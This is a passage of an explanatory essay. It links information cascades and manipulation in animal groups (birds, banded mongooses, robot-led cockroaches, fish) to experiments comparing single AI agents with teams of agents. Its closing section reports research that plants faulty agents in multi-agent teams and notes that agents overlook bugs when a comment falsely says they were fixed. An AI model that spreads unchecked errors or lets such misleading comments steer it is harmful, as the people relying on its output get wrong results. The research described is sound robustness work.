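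Every later bird is in the fourth bird's position, so the whole flock goes west, even if a thousand of them have impressions that favor east. No bird has reasoned badly. The third bird was right to think that west was the better bet, at odds of 7 to 3. The problem is that its behavior did not reveal its own impression to the others.

The first two birds are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise they split, their choices cancel out, and the next two birds start over. The flock therefore ends up at the wrong site with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. A flock of any size is right about 84% of the time, about as often as the majority of five birds voting independently.

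A cascade is easy to overturn because it rests on only two impressions, which together give odds of about 5.4 to 1. A bird that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, so it should follow its own impression instead. If the others know how reliable that bird is, they should follow it too.

Giraldeau, Valone and Templeton applied this theory to animals in 2002. They pointed out that cascades are possible because social animals often see only their neighbors' decisions and not the cues behind them. When mistakes have serious consequences, they argued, animals should pay attention to the cues rather than the decisions. Gray and Webster cite their work to explain how a few misinformed animals can set off a whole group. In one experiment they describe, sticklebacks followed their group to a feeding place they had already found to be poor. Starlings, by contrast, used others' behavior to judge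 a food source only if checking it themselves was difficult or disadvantageous.

*A brief natural history of misinformation* (Kong, Gallart and colleagues, 2025) reviewed many kinds of biological systems and found that organisms commonly pass on and use false information. One model in the review, described in The Debrief's *New study reveals misinformation isn't just a human problem*, shows how animals that rely too much on others can stay wrong because the others are wrong too.

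An alarm spreading through a flock differs from the worked example because a startled bird has no time to calculate what its neighbors know. But the number of fleeing birds can be misleading in the same way. Ten birds may take off because each saw a hawk, or because one made a mistake and the other nine copied it. Responding only when a threshold number of birds have fled filters out errors only if those birds reacted independently. Birds that leave at the same instant have had no time to copy each other, which may be why redshanks respond so quickly to simultaneous departures.

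### Copying where to look and copying what to do

A dancing bee influences where other scouts look, but each scout inspects the site before dancing for it. Ten dancers therefore represent ten judgments, even if one of them recruited the other nine. A bird that copies its neighbor's takeoff makes the alarm more convincing to the next bird without adding any evidence. AI agents that receive one another's findings can check them, as the scouts do, or build on them without checking, as the birds do.

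Bees have time to check a nest site because a hollow tree does not move. One swarm that Seeley, Visscher and Passino followed spent about 16 hours dancing over three days before it chose. A bird that checked every threat as thoroughly would eventually still be checking when a real hawk attacked. But birds do not always copy blindly. When a redshank sees a single neighbor leave and looks around before deciding, it treats the departure much as a scout bee treats a dance, as a reason to check for itself, though it escapes more slowly if the hawk is real.

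## Mongooses, cockroaches and fish: how a few members steer a group

A group can go wrong by mistake, as when a flock flees from a harmless crow, or because somebody steers it. Drongos do this from outside the group with false alarm calls, but members can do it too. Female banded mongooses lead their groups into fights that kill mostly males, and a few scented robots drew cockroaches into a shelter the insects usually avoid. In fish, a minority with a strong preference can get the majority to follow.

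### Fights that females start and males die in

Banded mongooses are small African carnivores that live in groups of about 20 adults. When two groups meet, they call, chase and bite one another, sometimes for over an hour. These fights cause at least 10% of adult deaths and 20% of infant deaths with a known cause, according to *Collective self-assessment in banded mongoose intergroup contests*. Among mammals, only chimpanzees, wolves, lions and some human societies match those figures.

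Rufus Johnstone and colleagues argued in *Exploitative leaders incite intergroup warfare in a social mammal* (2020) that females start fights to mate with males from the other group. Most mongooses stay in the group they were born in, so a female's male companions are often her relatives. The females all become fertile within about a week of one another, and dominant males follow them closely to keep other males away, but a fight distracts the dominant males.

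The data come from 10 to 12 groups in Uganda. Africa Geographic reports that the team had records of nearly 600 fights between 2000 and 2019, and knew whether the females were in oestrus for 539 of them. Thomasy's *When male mongooses fight, the females sneak away to have sex* reports that almost all the mongooses that died were male. *Fitness incentives to male fighters undermine fighting performance in intergroup contests* (Green, Sankey and colleagues, 2025) found that males from rival groups fathered 36 of 197 pups born after fights, or 18%. The females benefit because, according to earlier work on the same population, pups fathered by rival males are heavier and more likely to survive their first year.

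Oestrus makes fights between mongoose groups more likely. *Fighting and Mating Between Groups in a Cooperatively Breeding Mammal* (Cant, Otali and Mwanguhya, 2002) found that groups met rivals nearly four times as often when their females were in oestrus (0.059 times an hour) as when they were not (0.016). But in 142 of the 261 contests that Green and colleagues analyzed, neither group had females in oestrus, so The Columbian overstated the pattern when it reported that almost all fights start when females are fertile.

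The females do not have to force the males to follow them into rival territory, because a male that stays behind when the female he is guarding goes may lose his chance to father her pups. A guarding male therefore has much more to lose by not following than subordinate guineafowl, which could leave a monopolized patch and lose little.

### Why leaders who avoid the costs fight more

*Theoretical model of exploitative leadership in collective violence in animal societies* (Johnstone, Thompson and Cant, 2022) describes a model in which extreme aggression evolves when some members can start a fight that involves the whole group and those members gain more from it, or suffer less, than the others.

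A formula from a related model shows why. Hunt, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of democratic peace in animal societies*, adapt the Hawk–Dove game, in which two groups compete for a resource. If both play Dove, they share it. If one plays Hawk and the other Dove, the Hawk takes everything. If both play Hawk, they fight, and the loser pays a cost larger than the resource is worth. Playing Hawk pays well when most rivals play Dove, but less well as Hawks become common. If leaders alone decide, evolution settles on a probability of playing Hawk equal to

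*V*(leader) / *C*(leader),

where *V*(leader) is what a leader gains if the group wins the resource and *C*(leader) is what a leader loses if the group loses a fight.

Suppose the resource is worth 4 units to each member, and each member loses 8 if the group is defeated in a fight. The group then plays Hawk half the time. If the leader would lose only 5, the group plays Hawk 80% of the time, although everyone else would still lose 8. If the leader would lose less than 4, the group always plays Hawk.

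Meerkats fit this account. The dominant female is usually unrelated to her mate, so she has less to gain from mating with outside males, and Africa Geographic reports that she typically steers her group away from rivals. But comparing two species gives only weak evidence, since meerkats and banded mongooses differ in other ways too.

### Other reasons for mongoose fights

Males also lead their groups towards rivals. Cant and colleagues recorded 37 encounters in which at least one group had females in oestrus. Of these, 24 took place where the two groups' ranges overlapped, and 13 were forays deep into a rival's territory. Males led nine of the forays, always towards groups with fertile females, and females led four. Females may also steer the group less conspicuously, for example by drifting towards the boundary, but these counts do not show that they start most fights.

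Food and territory matter as well. Thompson, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *Causes and consequences of intergroup conflict in cooperative banded mongooses*, analyzed 16 years of data and found that encounters between groups were more likely when competition for food and mates was more intense across the population. Groups also had more encounters while they were growing. These factors could explain many of the fights outside oestrus, and females could still incite some of the rest.

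Not all males lose from these fights, either. Groups with females in oestrus won 64 of 104 contests against groups without, but winning did not protect the males' paternity. On average, winning groups lost the paternity of 12% of a litter to the rival group, while losing groups gained about 10%. This difference was not statistically significant, but Green and colleagues think some males in the losing groups were mating instead of fighting. The older males that guard the females seem to have the most to lose, because young males father few pups in their own group but fathered as large a share of the pups conceived during fights as older males did.

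Females lose something too, since Thompson and colleagues found that fights reduced the survival of litters. The unequal risk of death and the benefit of outside fathers are well established, but how often females take the lead is much less certain.

### Robots among cockroaches

The female mongooses belong to the groups they lead. In *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices*, Halloy, Sempo and colleagues (2007) tested whether outsiders could influence a group that accepted them as members. The researchers put cockroaches in an arena with two shelters, one darker than the other. Cockroaches like to rest in the dark and in company, so a group usually gathers in the darker shelter.

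The researchers then replaced four of the 16 insects with small robots. The robots looked nothing like cockroaches but carried a cockroach scent. They followed much the same rules as the insects, except that they preferred the lighter shelter.

| Group | Chose the darker shelter | Chose the lighter shelter |
|---|---|---|
| 16 cockroaches | 73% of trials | 27% |
| 12 cockroaches and 4 robots | 39% | 61% |

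The cockroaches also influenced the robots. Like the insects, the robots stayed longer where others were present, and in 39% of trials the cockroaches drew them into the darker shelter.

Cockroaches choose a shelter without first comparing the options, according to Scientific American's *Robotic Roaches Mess with Real Bugs' Minds*. Each one wanders in and out, and is less likely to leave a shelter that has more animals in it. Suppose the chance of leaving falls with the square of the number present, and that with equal numbers in each shelter, a cockroach is twice as likely to leave the lighter one. If 12 insects start out split evenly, they will tend to end up in the darker shelter. Adding four robots to the lighter shelter raises the number there from six to ten, which cuts an insect's chance of leaving to 36% of what it was, below the chance of leaving the darker shelter. Each insect that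 then moves to the lighter shelter widens this difference.

Timing matters in this example. If nine of the 12 insects have already settled in the dark shelter, the lighter one has only seven occupants, including the robots, and the group will probably choose the dark one.

The rule lets cockroaches gather in one place without a leader or any exchange of information about the shelters. But it depends on how many cockroaches are in a shelter, and the insects treated anything with the right scent as another cockroach, so the robots could keep them in a shelter without misleading them about how dark it was. Unlike a scout bee, which checks a site before adding her support, a cockroach that stays because of the robots immediately gives others a reason to stay.

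This is stronger evidence of control than the mongoose records, because the researchers added the robots themselves and could compare the results with groups of insects alone. A robot may need to do more to be accepted by other species. Papaspyros, Bonnet and colleagues (2019), in *Bidirectional interactions facilitate the integration of a robot into a shoal*, programmed a robotic lure to alternate between following a shoal of zebrafish and going against it, so that the fish would accept it. CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, reported a suggestion that robots could lure insect pests into traps. An outsider would then be using the group's usual rule for finding company to kill its members.

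### How a few informed animals can guide a group

The robots made up a quarter of the group. Iain Couzin and colleagues showed in *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move* (2005) that a much smaller share can be enough if the other members have no preference. In their simulation, each animal repeatedly does the following:

1. If a neighbor is too close, it turns away.
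2. Otherwise, it moves towards nearby animals and lines up with them.
3. If it is one of the few informed animals, it also leans towards a preferred direction.

An informed animal's new heading is the direction of **d** + ω**g**, where **d** is the direction it would take if it responded only to its neighbors, **g** is its preferred direction, and ω is the weight it gives that preference. Both vectors have length one. If they are at right angles and ω is 0.5, the animal's new heading is about 27 degrees from **d**, toward **g**.

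If five animals in a hundred do this, the group's average heading changes by little more than one degree. But the other 95 have no preferred direction, so they line up with the new average. The five then shift the average again, and the group gradually turns toward the direction they prefer. No animal has to signal, and the uninformed do not need to know who is informed, or even that anyone is.

Larger groups needed a smaller proportion of informed animals to travel equally accurately. This may be because independent random errors in the animals' headings partly cancel out, so the error in the group's average heading falls with the square root of group size. By this rough calculation, a group 100 times as large would need only a tenth of the proportion of informed animals. If four were needed among ten, about 40 would be needed among a thousand.

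An informed animal cannot increase its influence indefinitely by being more insistent. As ω rises, it travels more accurately but is more likely to leave the others behind. Informed animals that disagree also limit each other's control. In the simulations, groups with such disagreements either compromised or chose one direction, as the baboons and guineafowl did.

In the model, the informed animals need not act in the group's interest. They could be leading it to food or to a place that suits only them.

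### How uninformed fish returned control to the majority

Couzin and colleagues returned to disagreements in *Uninformed individuals promote democratic consensus in animal groups* (2011). In their simulations, a minority could defeat a slightly larger majority if it held its preference more strongly. Adding animals with no preference gave control back to the majority, but adding very many made the decisions noisier.

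They tested this with golden shiners, training six fish to swim to a blue target and five to swim to a yellow one. Golden shiners are naturally drawn to yellow, so the minority had the stronger preference. With only these 11 fish, the group usually went to yellow. When they added five or ten untrained fish, the group went to blue significantly more often. The result is more convincing because the untrained fish presumably shared the attraction to yellow, which should have helped the minority.

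As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose a blue-trained fish switches to yellow when at least half of the others are heading there, while a yellow-trained fish switches to blue only when at least 70% are heading there.

Without untrained fish, each blue-trained fish sees five others going to blue and five to yellow, so it gives up. Each yellow-trained fish sees only six of its ten companions (60%) going to blue, so it holds out, and yellow wins. If ten untrained fish are added and join the larger side, each yellow-trained fish sees 16 of its 20 companions (80%) going to blue. It gives up, and blue wins.

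The untrained fish thus amplify a majority of one fish. In the 2005 model, uninformed animals let a few informed ones lead because no other animals opposed them. When two informed factions compete, however, uninformed animals that respond to numbers favor the larger faction.

This result depends on how the untrained fish respond. If the ten in the example followed the most insistent fish instead, 15 would head to yellow and six to blue, and the minority would win. People without a strong opinion might well listen to whoever is loudest or can reach them most often, so the result does not imply that uninformed voters protect a democracy. The experiment also used one species, two targets and a majority of six to five. With ten untrained fish present, that "majority" was six of 21 fish, so it was the larger faction but not most of the group.

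### Does sharing decisions reduce fighting?

Political scientists have proposed that democracies fight less than autocracies because an autocrat can start a war for private gain. Hunt and colleagues asked whether this "democratic peace" could also arise in animals. In their version of the Hawk–Dove game, each member has some probability of favoring Hawk, and the group's probability of playing Hawk is a weighted average of its members' probabilities. Leaders have a weight of 1, and followers have a weight Ω between 0 and 1.

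In the main example, 30 of the 100 members are leaders, and a group that loses a fight suffers harm equal to twice the value of the resource. Each leader receives about 22% more of the winnings than a follower and bears about 18% less of the harm. The equations then give the following results.

| Weight of a follower's vote (Ω) | Chance that a group plays Hawk | Encounters that become fights | Average gain per encounter, as a share of the resource's value |
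|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 44% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 44% | 6% |
| 0.35 | 55% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 44% | 20% | 30% |

Sharing the decision equally more than halves the number of fights, and groups keep five times as much of what they compete for. But giving followers a little influence changes nothing. When the followers' influence, Ω, is 0.2, they always favor Dove, and evolution pushes the leaders to favor Hawk 97% of the time, which exactly cancels the followers' votes. Once Ω exceeds about 0.22, the leaders already favor Hawk all the time and can't compensate any further. Above about 0.54, the followers get the outcome they prefer.

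The result reverses if leaders are worse off than followers, for example because they fight at the front. Followers then favor more fighting, and sharing the decision produces what Hunt and colleagues call "democratic war". In the model, peace therefore comes from giving influence to those who lose most from fighting.

The model also assumes that all groups have the same structure, that the division of influence never changes, and that everyone goes along with the decision. The last assumption fits banded mongooses imperfectly if some males mate instead of fighting. Hunt and colleagues point out that the mongooses' frequent, violent fights match the prediction for groups whose leaders benefit, but this is only one species, and it had already inspired the theory of exploitative leadership. A real test would compare many species or groups and measure who influences decisions about fighting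 in particular, because influence can differ from one decision to another. Meerkats, for instance, share the decision to stop foraging, but the dominant female decides which burrow they return to.

### How capture differs when decisions are shared

Giving followers more weight can restrain a leader who profits at their expense, but it would not have protected the cockroaches, whose decision was already shared. The robots steered that decision by adding to the numbers in one shelter. Couzin's informed animals could steer a shared decision without adding members, by consistently favoring one direction while most of the group has no preference.

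An exploitative leader becomes less dangerous if it has to suffer the harm its choices cause, or if the others can refuse to follow. A group that decides by numbers needs some way to tell who belongs to it, or members that check the options for themselves. Uninformed members can help such a group resist an insistent minority, as the untrained shiners did, but they are also the easiest for an outsider to lead.

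## A controlled comparison of five ways to organize AI agents

Biologists can add robots to a group of cockroaches, but they cannot make a troop of baboons switch between obeying a leader and voting. Researchers can make this kind of change with AI agents by running the same language models on the same tasks and changing only who can send messages to whom. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, released by Kim and colleagues in December 2025 and since revised, reports a large experiment of this kind. It found that the best arrangement depends heavily on the task, and that on average teams did no better than one agent working alone.

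### How the experiment worked

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid teams. They first tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in each of these five arrangements on four benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, for a total of 180 configurations. The strongest models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but newer models have since superseded all nine. The revised paper adds two programming benchmarks, bringing the total to 260 configurations.

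The original benchmarks consist of 50 questions for a junior financial analyst, 100 questions whose answers are spread across several websites, 100 office tasks such as managing calendars and email, and 100 crafting tasks in the video game Minecraft. The researchers used only 20 tasks from each of the two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, because they are expensive to run.

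The teams usually had three workers. A centralized team also had an orchestrator, which could assign work and review the results for up to five rounds. The members of a decentralized team debated for three rounds. An independent team joined its members' answers without a vote, so its results do not test Condorcet's theorem.

All the arrangements used the same tools and task instructions. Kim and colleagues also tried to give them equal computing budgets, so that a team wouldn't do better simply because it did more computing. The budgets averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt (a token is a word or part of one).

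### Results by task

The table gives average success rates over the nine models on the four original benchmarks.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | Centralized, 63% | Independent, 55% |
| Web browsing | 32% | Decentralized, 35% | Independent, 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | Decentralized, 66% | Independent, 56% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | Hybrid, 35% | Independent, 17% |

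Kim and colleagues report these differences as percentages of the single agent's score. Centralized teams scored 80.8% higher on financial analysis, a gain of 28 percentage points. Every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower on crafting. Decentralized teams scored 9.2% higher on web browsing, or about three more correct answers in a hundred.

Across the four benchmarks combined, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out for three of the four types of team. Single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, decentralized teams 47.7%, centralized teams 46.3% and hybrid teams 45.2%. Only independent teams did clearly worse, at 37.0%.

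Financial questions suit a team because they are easy to divide, so one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs and a third looks at competitors. A single agent tended to run one search after another and cover less ground. However, independent teams, which exchanged no messages, gained about 20 points, compared with 28 for centralized teams. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from having several agents work on the question rather than from an orchestrator directing them. The scoring may also have helped teams, since graders used experts' lists of what a good answer should contain, and three combined answers may cover more of a list than one.

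Despite their poor record elsewhere, independent teams did about as well as single agents on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. Averaged over the nine models the researchers list for this benchmark, independent teams solved 35% of the tasks, single agents 34% and centralized teams 28%. These averages are rough, with only 20 tasks per model, but they show no benefit from an orchestrator.

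### Why splitting a sequential task hurts

Kim and colleagues illustrate the crafting losses with the task of making a diorite wall, a kind of stone block in Minecraft. A single agent needed three steps. It looked up the recipe, which calls for six pieces of diorite in a two-by-three pattern, moved the diorite onto the crafting grid, and crafted the wall.

A centralized team split the same job among three workers. One researched the recipe, another checked the inventory, and the third did the crafting. The split saved no time, because looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory, and the team used part of its budget to assign the work and report the results.

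Longer recipes create another problem because each action changes what is available for the next one. If one worker turns the team's only logs into planks while another is planning to burn them as fuel, the second worker can no longer carry out its plan. A single agent avoids this because it sees the result of each action before choosing the next.

A good orchestrator would have given the whole crafting task to one worker, so the crafting scores show what happens when a team divides a task that it shouldn't. Kim and colleagues did not tune their prompts for each model and acknowledge that doing so might change the results, so a team with better prompts might lose less.

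### What coordination costs

The researchers defined coordination overhead as the percentage increase in turns compared with a single agent, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response.

| Arrangement | Turns per task | Overhead | Successes per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | – | 67.7 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 42.4 |
| Decentralized | 26.1 | 263% | 23.9 |
| Centralized | 27.7 | 285% | 21.5 |
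| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 13.6 |

If every arrangement uses 4,800 tokens in total, a single agent has about 670 for each turn, a centralized team about 170 and a hybrid team about 110. Kim and colleagues argue that team members therefore have too few tokens to reason with, especially on tasks that involve many tools.

But the budgets may not have been equal. Single agents and centralized teams succeeded about equally often, so the last column implies that the centralized teams used roughly three times as many tokens, unless the two token counts cover different things. The settings also allowed at most 10 steps for a single agent, 27 in total for the three members of a decentralized team, and 45 in total for the workers in a centralized team. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, note that the paper describes no token limit enforced on each attempt.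 *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an audit of nine comparisons between teams and single agents, classes the budgets as only "approximately matched".

If the teams did have more computing power, their average result is worse than it looks, and their gain on financial analysis is less impressive.

Larger teams need disproportionately more turns. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724,

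where *T* is the number of turns and *n* the number of agents. It gives about 24 turns for three agents and 69 for six. They conclude that under a fixed budget, the reasoning available to each agent becomes too thin beyond three or four agents. That limit is doubtful. They fitted the formula to averages for whole topologies, which differ in more than size, and in their own trials with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best in a team of seven.

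The researchers also mixed strong and weak models in centralized teams on the web-browsing questions. A team with GPT-5 as the orchestrator and the much weaker GPT-5 nano as the workers answered 19% correctly, compared with 21% when the roles were reversed. Teams with stronger workers also did better than teams with a stronger orchestrator when the models were Google's (23% to 18%) or Anthropic's (42% to 37%). These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, although all three are in the same direction. If they are real, an orchestrator can be less capable than the agents it directs.

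### What the error amplification figures measure

The experiment's most quoted results are its figures for error amplification: 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized. These figures cannot be ratios of a team's task failure rate to a single agent's. Single agents failed 53% of the time, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often.

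Kim and colleagues use two measures. The quoted figures are "trace-level" estimates, which they derived from the tokens in execution traces, which record what agents wrote and did. These estimates are closer to a measure of the extra work that mistakes cause than to an error rate. The task-level measure divides a team's error rate by a single agent's, and its values are only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates give similar or lower ratios of 1.18 for independent teams and about 1.0 for the other three.

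The researchers' classification of errors is more informative about what an orchestrator does. It gives the following rates.

| Type of error | Baseline | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12–19% | 17% | 12% | 9% |
| Accumulated calculation errors | 21–24% | 23% | 18% | 18% |
| Leaving out something already established | 16–25% | 24% | 11% | 8% |
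| Misunderstandings between agents | – | 0% | 3% | 2% |

Independent teams made mistakes about as often as the baseline because nobody checked their work. Teams whose members checked one another's work made fewer mistakes, with or without an orchestrator. The orchestrator helped most with catching omissions. In these teams it cross-checked the workers' reasoning before combining it, whereas a hub that only relays messages could spread an error to everyone. Hybrid teams had the most misunderstandings (12%), and their rate of calculation errors (26%) was higher than the baseline's.

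These rates support the idea that checking keeps errors from spreading, but the amplification figures add little further support. In a statistical model that also accounted for the task, the language model and other features of the team, amplification by itself did not significantly predict success (p = 0.66, where the conventional threshold is below 0.05). Kim and colleagues found that higher amplification went with lower success where single agents already did well. That result remained significant after they allowed for similarities between results from the same benchmark (p = 0.030), but not after they corrected for testing 19 effects at once. They also measured only one amplification value for each topology and applied it to every benchmark, so it is hard to separate the effect of amplification from the effects of other differences between the topologies.

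The first version of the paper reported that amplified errors did more harm in tasks with many tools. After the researchers added the two programming benchmarks, that effect changed sign and was no longer significant.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also offer a rule for deciding when to use a team. If a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of a set of tasks, adding agents is unlikely to help. The rule comes from the same statistical model, in which the benefit of more agents is proportional to

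0.040 − 0.236 × *P*,

where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The benefit reaches zero when *P* is 0.17, which corresponds to about 45%.

Both numbers in the formula are uncertain. The estimate of 0.040 could easily be zero or negative (p = 0.49), and the threshold depends on it. The figure of 0.236 is significant in a simple analysis, but results from the same benchmark tend to resemble one another, so the 260 configurations provide less independent evidence than 260 unrelated ones would. Once the researchers correct for this, the figure is no longer significant (p = 0.105). The single agent's success rate still predicts success in general, but this shows that all arrangements do better on easier tasks, not that teams stop helping.

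The four original benchmarks only partly fit the rule. Decentralized teams did slightly better than single agents on the office tasks, even though single agents already scored 63%. On the financial questions, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% when working alone, just above the threshold, and 79% in centralized teams. The effects of difficulty and task structure are also hard to separate. Single agents scored much higher on crafting than on financial analysis, but crafting is also more sequential, and either difference could explain why teams did badly at it.

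The programming benchmarks are a better test, because the tasks stay the same while the models vary. Kim and colleagues report that the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 model-benchmark pairs. Their full list of scores has 18 pairs. The best team beat the single agent in all nine pairs where the single agent scored below 45%. In the other nine, it won once, tied once and lost seven times.

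These results are weaker than they look for two reasons. The samples are so small that in more than a third of the pairs, the best team and the single agent differed by one task out of 20. Random error also tends to make the rule look right. If a single agent and a team would each solve 45% of such tasks in the long run, a single agent that scores 55% by luck will probably beat the team, and one that scores 35% by bad luck will probably lose to it. The rule predicts both outcomes. Yang and Shi simulated a test of this size and found that the rule would be right 60% of the time even if the benefit of a team did not depend on the single agent's ability. But it would be right in 15 of 16 pairs only about 1% of the time, so this bias alone probably doesn't explain the result.

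Comparing the single agent with the best of four teams also favors the teams. If all five arrangements were equally good, the best team would beat the single agent about 80% of the time by luck. The nine gains below 45% are therefore unremarkable, but it is striking that the best team won only once above 45%. The evidence that teams rarely help a strong agent is better than the evidence that they help a weak one. A developer who picks one topology in advance will also do worse than the best of four. For example, a centralized team beat the single agent in only five of the nine pairs below 45%.

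In the journal version of the paper, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) call the threshold a "practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

### A test with customers

Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service, where an agent has to follow a company's policy while a customer supplies information bit by bit. They used airline, retail and telecom tasks, with another language model playing the customer. In their centralized team, an orchestrator spoke to the customer, a second agent read and changed the database, and a third advised on policy. They published their plan in advance, then compared this team with a single agent in about 7,950 conversations.

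The team never outscored a single agent in the 12 combinations of model and task in the primary analysis, and it scored 28 percentage points lower on average. In two combinations, single agents scored well below 45%, so the rule predicted that a team would help. Instead, the team scored 19% with GPT-5 nano, compared with 33% for a single agent, and 12% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 34%.

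Some of the losses elsewhere reflect the limit Yang and Shi put on the team's tokens. With Gemini 3 Flash, success on the telecom tasks fell from 91% to 11%, but the team ran out of tokens in 68% of conversations. The limit does not explain the result for GPT-5 nano, whose team succeeded in only 20% of the telecom conversations it finished. Without a limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

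A flaw in the team's design probably explains more. The orchestrator could not see the specifications of the database tools, so the database agent carried out only about a quarter of its orders exactly as written. Some orders named tools that did not exist. Yang and Shi built a fix that raised the share to 72% in a small trial, but they did not repeat the experiment with it. The team might have lost by less if its orchestrator had known what its workers could do.

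The choice of simulated customer also affected the results. In one combination where the single agent scored close to 45%, the team matched it with one simulated customer and beat it by 10 points with another.

The experiment therefore shows that a team does not always help when the score is below 45%, but it is weaker evidence that no team could help. Customer service may also be more like crafting than financial analysis, because each step depends on the customer's last reply and there is little that several agents can usefully do at once.

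### How well the model predicts the best arrangement

Kim and colleagues report that their statistical model picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of the configurations they had held back from it, compared with 20% for random guessing. The held-back configurations came from the same benchmarks as those used to fit the model, although they described them as "unseen tasks" in a summary for Google Research. The model predicted success rates much less accurately on a benchmark left out of the fitting entirely.

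The model explains only about 37% of the variation in success rates, even within familiar benchmarks (cross-validated R² of 0.373). The figure was 51% in the first version of the paper, before the researchers added the programming tasks. This drop suggests that the earlier model partly reflected peculiarities of its four benchmarks.

The researchers also applied the model to three newer language models on the web-browsing questions. It predicted that hybrid teams would score highest for all three, at 56%. The actual results were as follows.

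| Model | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 40% | 44% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% | 40% | 40% |

The formula predicted the wrong arrangement every time. The 45% rule did better, since the two Gemini models, which started well below the threshold, each gained 14 points from the best team, while GPT-5.2 gained only three. Testing arrangements on a sample of the actual tasks is likely to be more reliable than choosing one by the formula.

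### What else the same budget could buy

A developer who has the budget for a team could instead run a single agent several times and take the majority answer. This is the closest equivalent of Condorcet's jury, but Kim and colleagues did not include it among their five arrangements.

Repeated attempts are often a better choice than a team. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined studies that compared a team with both a single attempt and repeated attempts. The team beat the single attempt in 123 cases, but in 53 of those it did not beat repeated attempts. He also reanalyzed results from Choi and colleagues that show how this happens. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%. But a vote among the same five agents before they debated was right 74.7% of the time. The improvement came from having five answers, and the debate slightly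 reduced it.

Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, report a similar result for teams designed by software. These teams consistently did worse than a vote among one agent's repeated answers and cost up to ten times as much. The tests included BrowseComp-Plus, the same web-browsing benchmark on which decentralized teams gained three points over a single attempt. That gain might have disappeared if the teams had been compared with a vote instead. Teams designed by human experts did better than those designed by software, so poor design accounts for part of the shortfall.

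Another option is to use the whole budget on one agent's longer or more thorough attempt. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) analyzes this choice mathematically, and its comparison depends on how quickly a single agent improves at the task with extra computation. A single agent with all the information can also use less computation than a team. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* describes a simulated Mars rover whose decisions came either from one agent that saw the whole situation or from a team that divided it into telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning. The single agent used far fewer tokens and much less time. Its decisions were also slightly more accurate, though the difference was not statistically significant.

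Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a mathematical reason to expect such results. If all the agents start with the same information and cannot gather more, exchanging messages cannot add any information. The crafting team's workers, for example, could all see the same inventory from the start. Discussion may still help agents reason, but letting one agent make more attempts may help too. The argument does not apply to the financial questions, because each worker could search different documents and give the orchestrator facts that the other workers lacked.

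## Planted errors: how one wrong message spreads through a team of AI agents

Success rates show how often a team of agents fails, but not where a failure began or which agents passed it on. Researchers can trace this by planting a mistake in one agent's work and following it through the team. Their results seem to disagree about the hub, the agent at the center of a centralized team. In an early experiment, performance dropped least in teams with a judge or critic at the top when another member went wrong. In a later one, a hub that accepted a false claim passed it to every worker.

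### Faulty workers and a sound judge

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, ran six existing multi-agent programs on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now very old models. They made one agent in each program faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or by altering its messages before they reached the other agents. The tasks were programming, trick arithmetic, translation and judging text quality.

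Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, by 10.5% in flat teams, where all the agents talk to one another, and by 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent hands its work to the next. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2%, so the exact size of their drop is uncertain. The three types of team ranked in the same order for both models and both ways of planting errors.

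In the hierarchical teams, however, the faulty agent was always one that did the work, never the one that gave the final answer. In one of these teams, two debaters answered the same question and a judge chose between their answers, so the judge usually had a good answer to compare with the bad one. The experiment therefore shows that a sound checker helps, but it did not test what happens when the agent at the top is wrong.

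Huang and colleagues came closer to that question in a small follow-up, where they corrupted agents that give instructions. In Camel, where one agent directs another, the programming score was 25.3 with a faulty director and 29.3 with a faulty assistant. In MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, it was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. They conclude that errors do more damage in agents that assign tasks. That is plausible, but neither program was one of the hierarchical ones, and the test had 164 problems, so each gap is only seven or eight problems and could be due to chance.

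Some mistakes were much harder to catch than others. Code that ran but did the wrong thing hurt teams more than code with broken syntax. Agents could also overlook a bug if a comment beside it said somebody had already fixed it.

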